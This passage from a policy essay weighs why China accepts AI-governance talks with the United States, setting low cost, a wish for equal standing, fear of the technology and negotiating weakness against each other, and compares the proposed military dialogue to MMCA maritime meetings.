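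The model has weaknesses. Chinese officers could use the meetings to protest against chip controls, as they have used MMCA meetings to protest against patrols. Beijing could also cancel the meetings in a crisis, as it did with MMCA meetings in 2022. AI failures are also harder to review than collisions, because only the side that owns the software can examine it, whereas both crews in a close pass at sea know roughly what happened and can argue over the video.

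A dialogue of this kind would fill the biggest gap in the current arrangement by including people who operate weapons. It would also be a better test of Beijing's attitude to danger than the trade officials' talks, because it would cover the machines that American ships encounter.

### Why Beijing accepts these talks

The simplest explanation for China's willingness to talk is that the talks require very little of it, but this is only part of the explanation. Nothing the two governments have published obliges China to reveal how a model works, stop building a weapon or accept an inspection. Kimmel reports a view among American hawks that Beijing gains from long negotiations because they delay changes it does not want. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as adding a result to a summit document or looking responsible. The lack of demands on China does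 not explain why it did not sign the Seoul blueprint or why the statement in Lima took a year.

China's wish for equal standing explains more of the pattern. China accepted the nuclear statement with Biden after declining to endorse the Seoul blueprint, and Xi and Guo have both described the two countries as AI powers of the same rank. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo called the dialogue "integral" to the new relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Bessent's description of the two countries as "No. 1" and "No. 2" is less flattering to China. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead.

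However, Beijing does not want to appear to be governing AI with the United States alone. In the same remarks, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan likewise argues that poorer countries must be included. Status alone also cannot explain why China chose these subjects, since talks on almost any aspect of AI would have placed it beside the United States.

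Fear of the technology probably helps explain the choice. Xi called for human control in both September and November, and Chinese specialists worry about nuclear errors and terrorist use, the areas where the two governments' interests overlap most. But a government acting mainly out of fear would probably have moved faster than Beijing, which let four months pass before the first talks and would not say in October when the next would be. Washington was hardly faster, so the delay is weak evidence about either side.

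Some evidence also supports the argument from weakness. Beijing has agreed to exchange views and report incidents, neither of which reveals much, but no Chinese text mentions the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. Such an exchange could show American experts where Chinese models fall short.

China agreed to most of what it has accepted so far because it had to give up little and was treated as an equal. Fear of the technology has influenced which risks the two sides discuss. Beijing could show that this fear plays a larger role by naming a PLA office to respond on the incident channel, though there is no public sign that Washington has asked for one.
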